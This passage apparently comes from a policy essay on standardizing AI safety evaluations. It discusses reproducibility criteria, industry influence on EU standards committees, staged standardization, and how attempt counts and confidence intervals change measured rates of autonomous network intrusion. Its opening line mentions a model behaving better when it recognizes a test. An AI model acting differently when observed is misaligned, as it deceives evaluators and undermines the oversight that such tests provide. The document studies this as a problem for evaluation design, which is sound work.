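- External validity: the result holds outside the test. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test undermines this.
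- Reproducibility: another team can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.
- Portability: people other than the designers can run it.

These criteria should outlast any one benchmark, but the taskforce would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and those would be its hardest decisions.

In 2025, Ziosi and several co-authors suggested aligning developers' safety frameworks with existing risk-management standards, which cover matters such as who is responsible for a risk and how often to review it. This could begin without waiting for a new committee. However, even a well-run review process will not help much if the tests it relies on miss the danger.

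These proposals are partly compatible with the division of labour. Roberts and Ziosi also want safety institutes to write detailed specifications, and they object to formal bodies doing it. They found that the formal bodies had only weak links with the institutes. A taskforce inside the EU's institutions could be closer to the regulator than ISO is, but developers might then face different specifications in Europe and elsewhere.

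### Developers' practice as the standard

While formal bodies wait, developers decide what counts as adequate testing. A committee that acts later may only be able to write down what developers already do, as SAE did with Tesla's plug. This has happened to some extent in the EU, whose code requires a safety framework much like those developers had already published.

Starting early in a committee would not necessarily reduce the companies' influence. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Europe's AI standards committees are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group interviewed more than ten people involved in the work. It is not neutral, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees made a similar complaint about international committees, where each country has one vote. They said that large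 companies gain influence over several votes by placing experts on several national committees.

The group also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, about how the Commission had handled the matter. In November 2026, the ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency would help outsiders see who proposed a weak rule, but civil society groups would still lack the staff to write a better one.

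Another reply is that developers' testing practices are easier to replace than a plug. Because D is small, a regulator can require a new evaluation without making anyone's products incompatible. The regulator would still need enough expertise to know that the new evaluation was better and enough political support to insist on it.

A committee might not reveal which proposal is better, either. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the firm with the better proposal holds out longer because it has more to gain from winning. But a developer may hold out against a safety standard because having none is cheaper, so its persistence would be poor evidence that it has a better proposal.

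The concern about waiting is therefore more serious for rules on when a developer must stop or what it must disclose, because a delay does little to settle them. It may help a committee choose between tests. Developers can also become less strict in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it weakened its commitment to pause.

### Standardizing in stages

Staged standardization sets different parts of a standard at different times. In *Mediating and catalysing innovation* (2016), Charles Featherston and colleagues offer a framework for anticipating which standards an emerging technology will need as it develops. Faveri and colleagues looked at nanotechnology, telecommunications and other fields, and they include early definition and measurement standards among their lessons for AI. Their five-year plan for governments devotes the first 18 months to foundations and early standards, and begins work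 on verification systems after two years.

Uricchio and Scagliola (2026), in *Governing the Rule Space*, suggest making quantum technology standards more binding as the technology matures. Early standards would cover vocabulary, measurement methods and modular interfaces. Stricter requirements could follow as use and risk increased. Expiry and review dates would keep a temporary standard from becoming permanent by default.

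They also propose annual reviews of policy on quantum supply chains. Crossing a published threshold would require the authority to compare alternatives and justify its choice, but would not automatically trigger a particular rule. They warn that frequent changes can weaken political accountability unless the authority makes its aims and thresholds public. Their framework is untested, and they say a proper trial would compare decisions made with and without it.

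A standard for testing whether a model can break into a company's computer network without human help would first need to define an attempt. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding each time it tries, a developer that allows one attempt per task would report a success rate of about 5%. One that allows ten and counts any success would report about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the danger threshold were 20%, the same model would fall below it under the first developer's test and above it under the second's.

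Agreeing on ten attempts would still leave the model's success rate uncertain. If the model succeeds on 10 of 50 tasks, its measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. A binding rule would therefore have to specify whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval counts. Using the upper end is more cautious and gives developers a reason to run more tasks, because a larger sample narrows the interval.

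The stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the standard would set | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of "attempt", "success" and "without human help" | Two teams classify the same recorded attempts in the same way |
| Measurement | Attempts per task, computing budget, treatment of cheating | Two independent teams get similar results for the same model |
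| Reporting | The score, its margin of error and any attempts left out | Regulators can compare reports from several developers |
| Binding requirement | The score at which a developer must add safeguards | Regular review, with an expiry date unless the authority renews the rule |

Comparing two teams' results is an idea borrowed from the IETF's requirement for independent programs. The comparison can expose an ambiguous instruction, but both teams can get the same result and still miss what the model could do with better tools. Before the rule becomes binding, other specialists should therefore try to get more out of the model than the standard procedure does.

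Containment should not have to wait for the last stage, because a failure can harm outsiders while the test is still being developed. Mandatory incident reporting could also start early, since it does not depend on an accurate score.

If each of the four stages took 18 months and began only when the previous one ended, the binding requirement would take six years. The stages would have to overlap, with different bodies responsible for different parts. A formal body could maintain the vocabulary and measurement rules, while a safety institute kept the tasks private and replaced them when they became too easy for models.

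EU law currently offers limited support for this, because the presumption of conformity applies only to harmonised standards that the Commission has listed. In October 2026, the Commission proposed letting companies use interim results to help show compliance, and letting other organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. It also proposed binding deadlines, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The plan, which the European Parliament and the Council still have to approve, is meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. That would help with standards for vocabulary and procedures, but it would still be far too slow for individual tests.

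Staging is hardest to apply when the danger grows faster than the ability to measure it. Uricchio and Scagliola would make standards stricter as both maturity and risk increase, but the two may not increase together. A model might be able to break into networks before anyone has a reliable test for that ability. The lack of a reliable test would then be a reason to make the standard voluntary, but the risk would be a reason to make it binding.

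One option is to require safeguards until a valid test shows that they are unnecessary. This would give developers a reason to help improve the tests, since a better test could free a harmless model from restrictions. It would also delay some useful, harmless models. An authority would still need a rough way to decide which models are capable enough to be covered.
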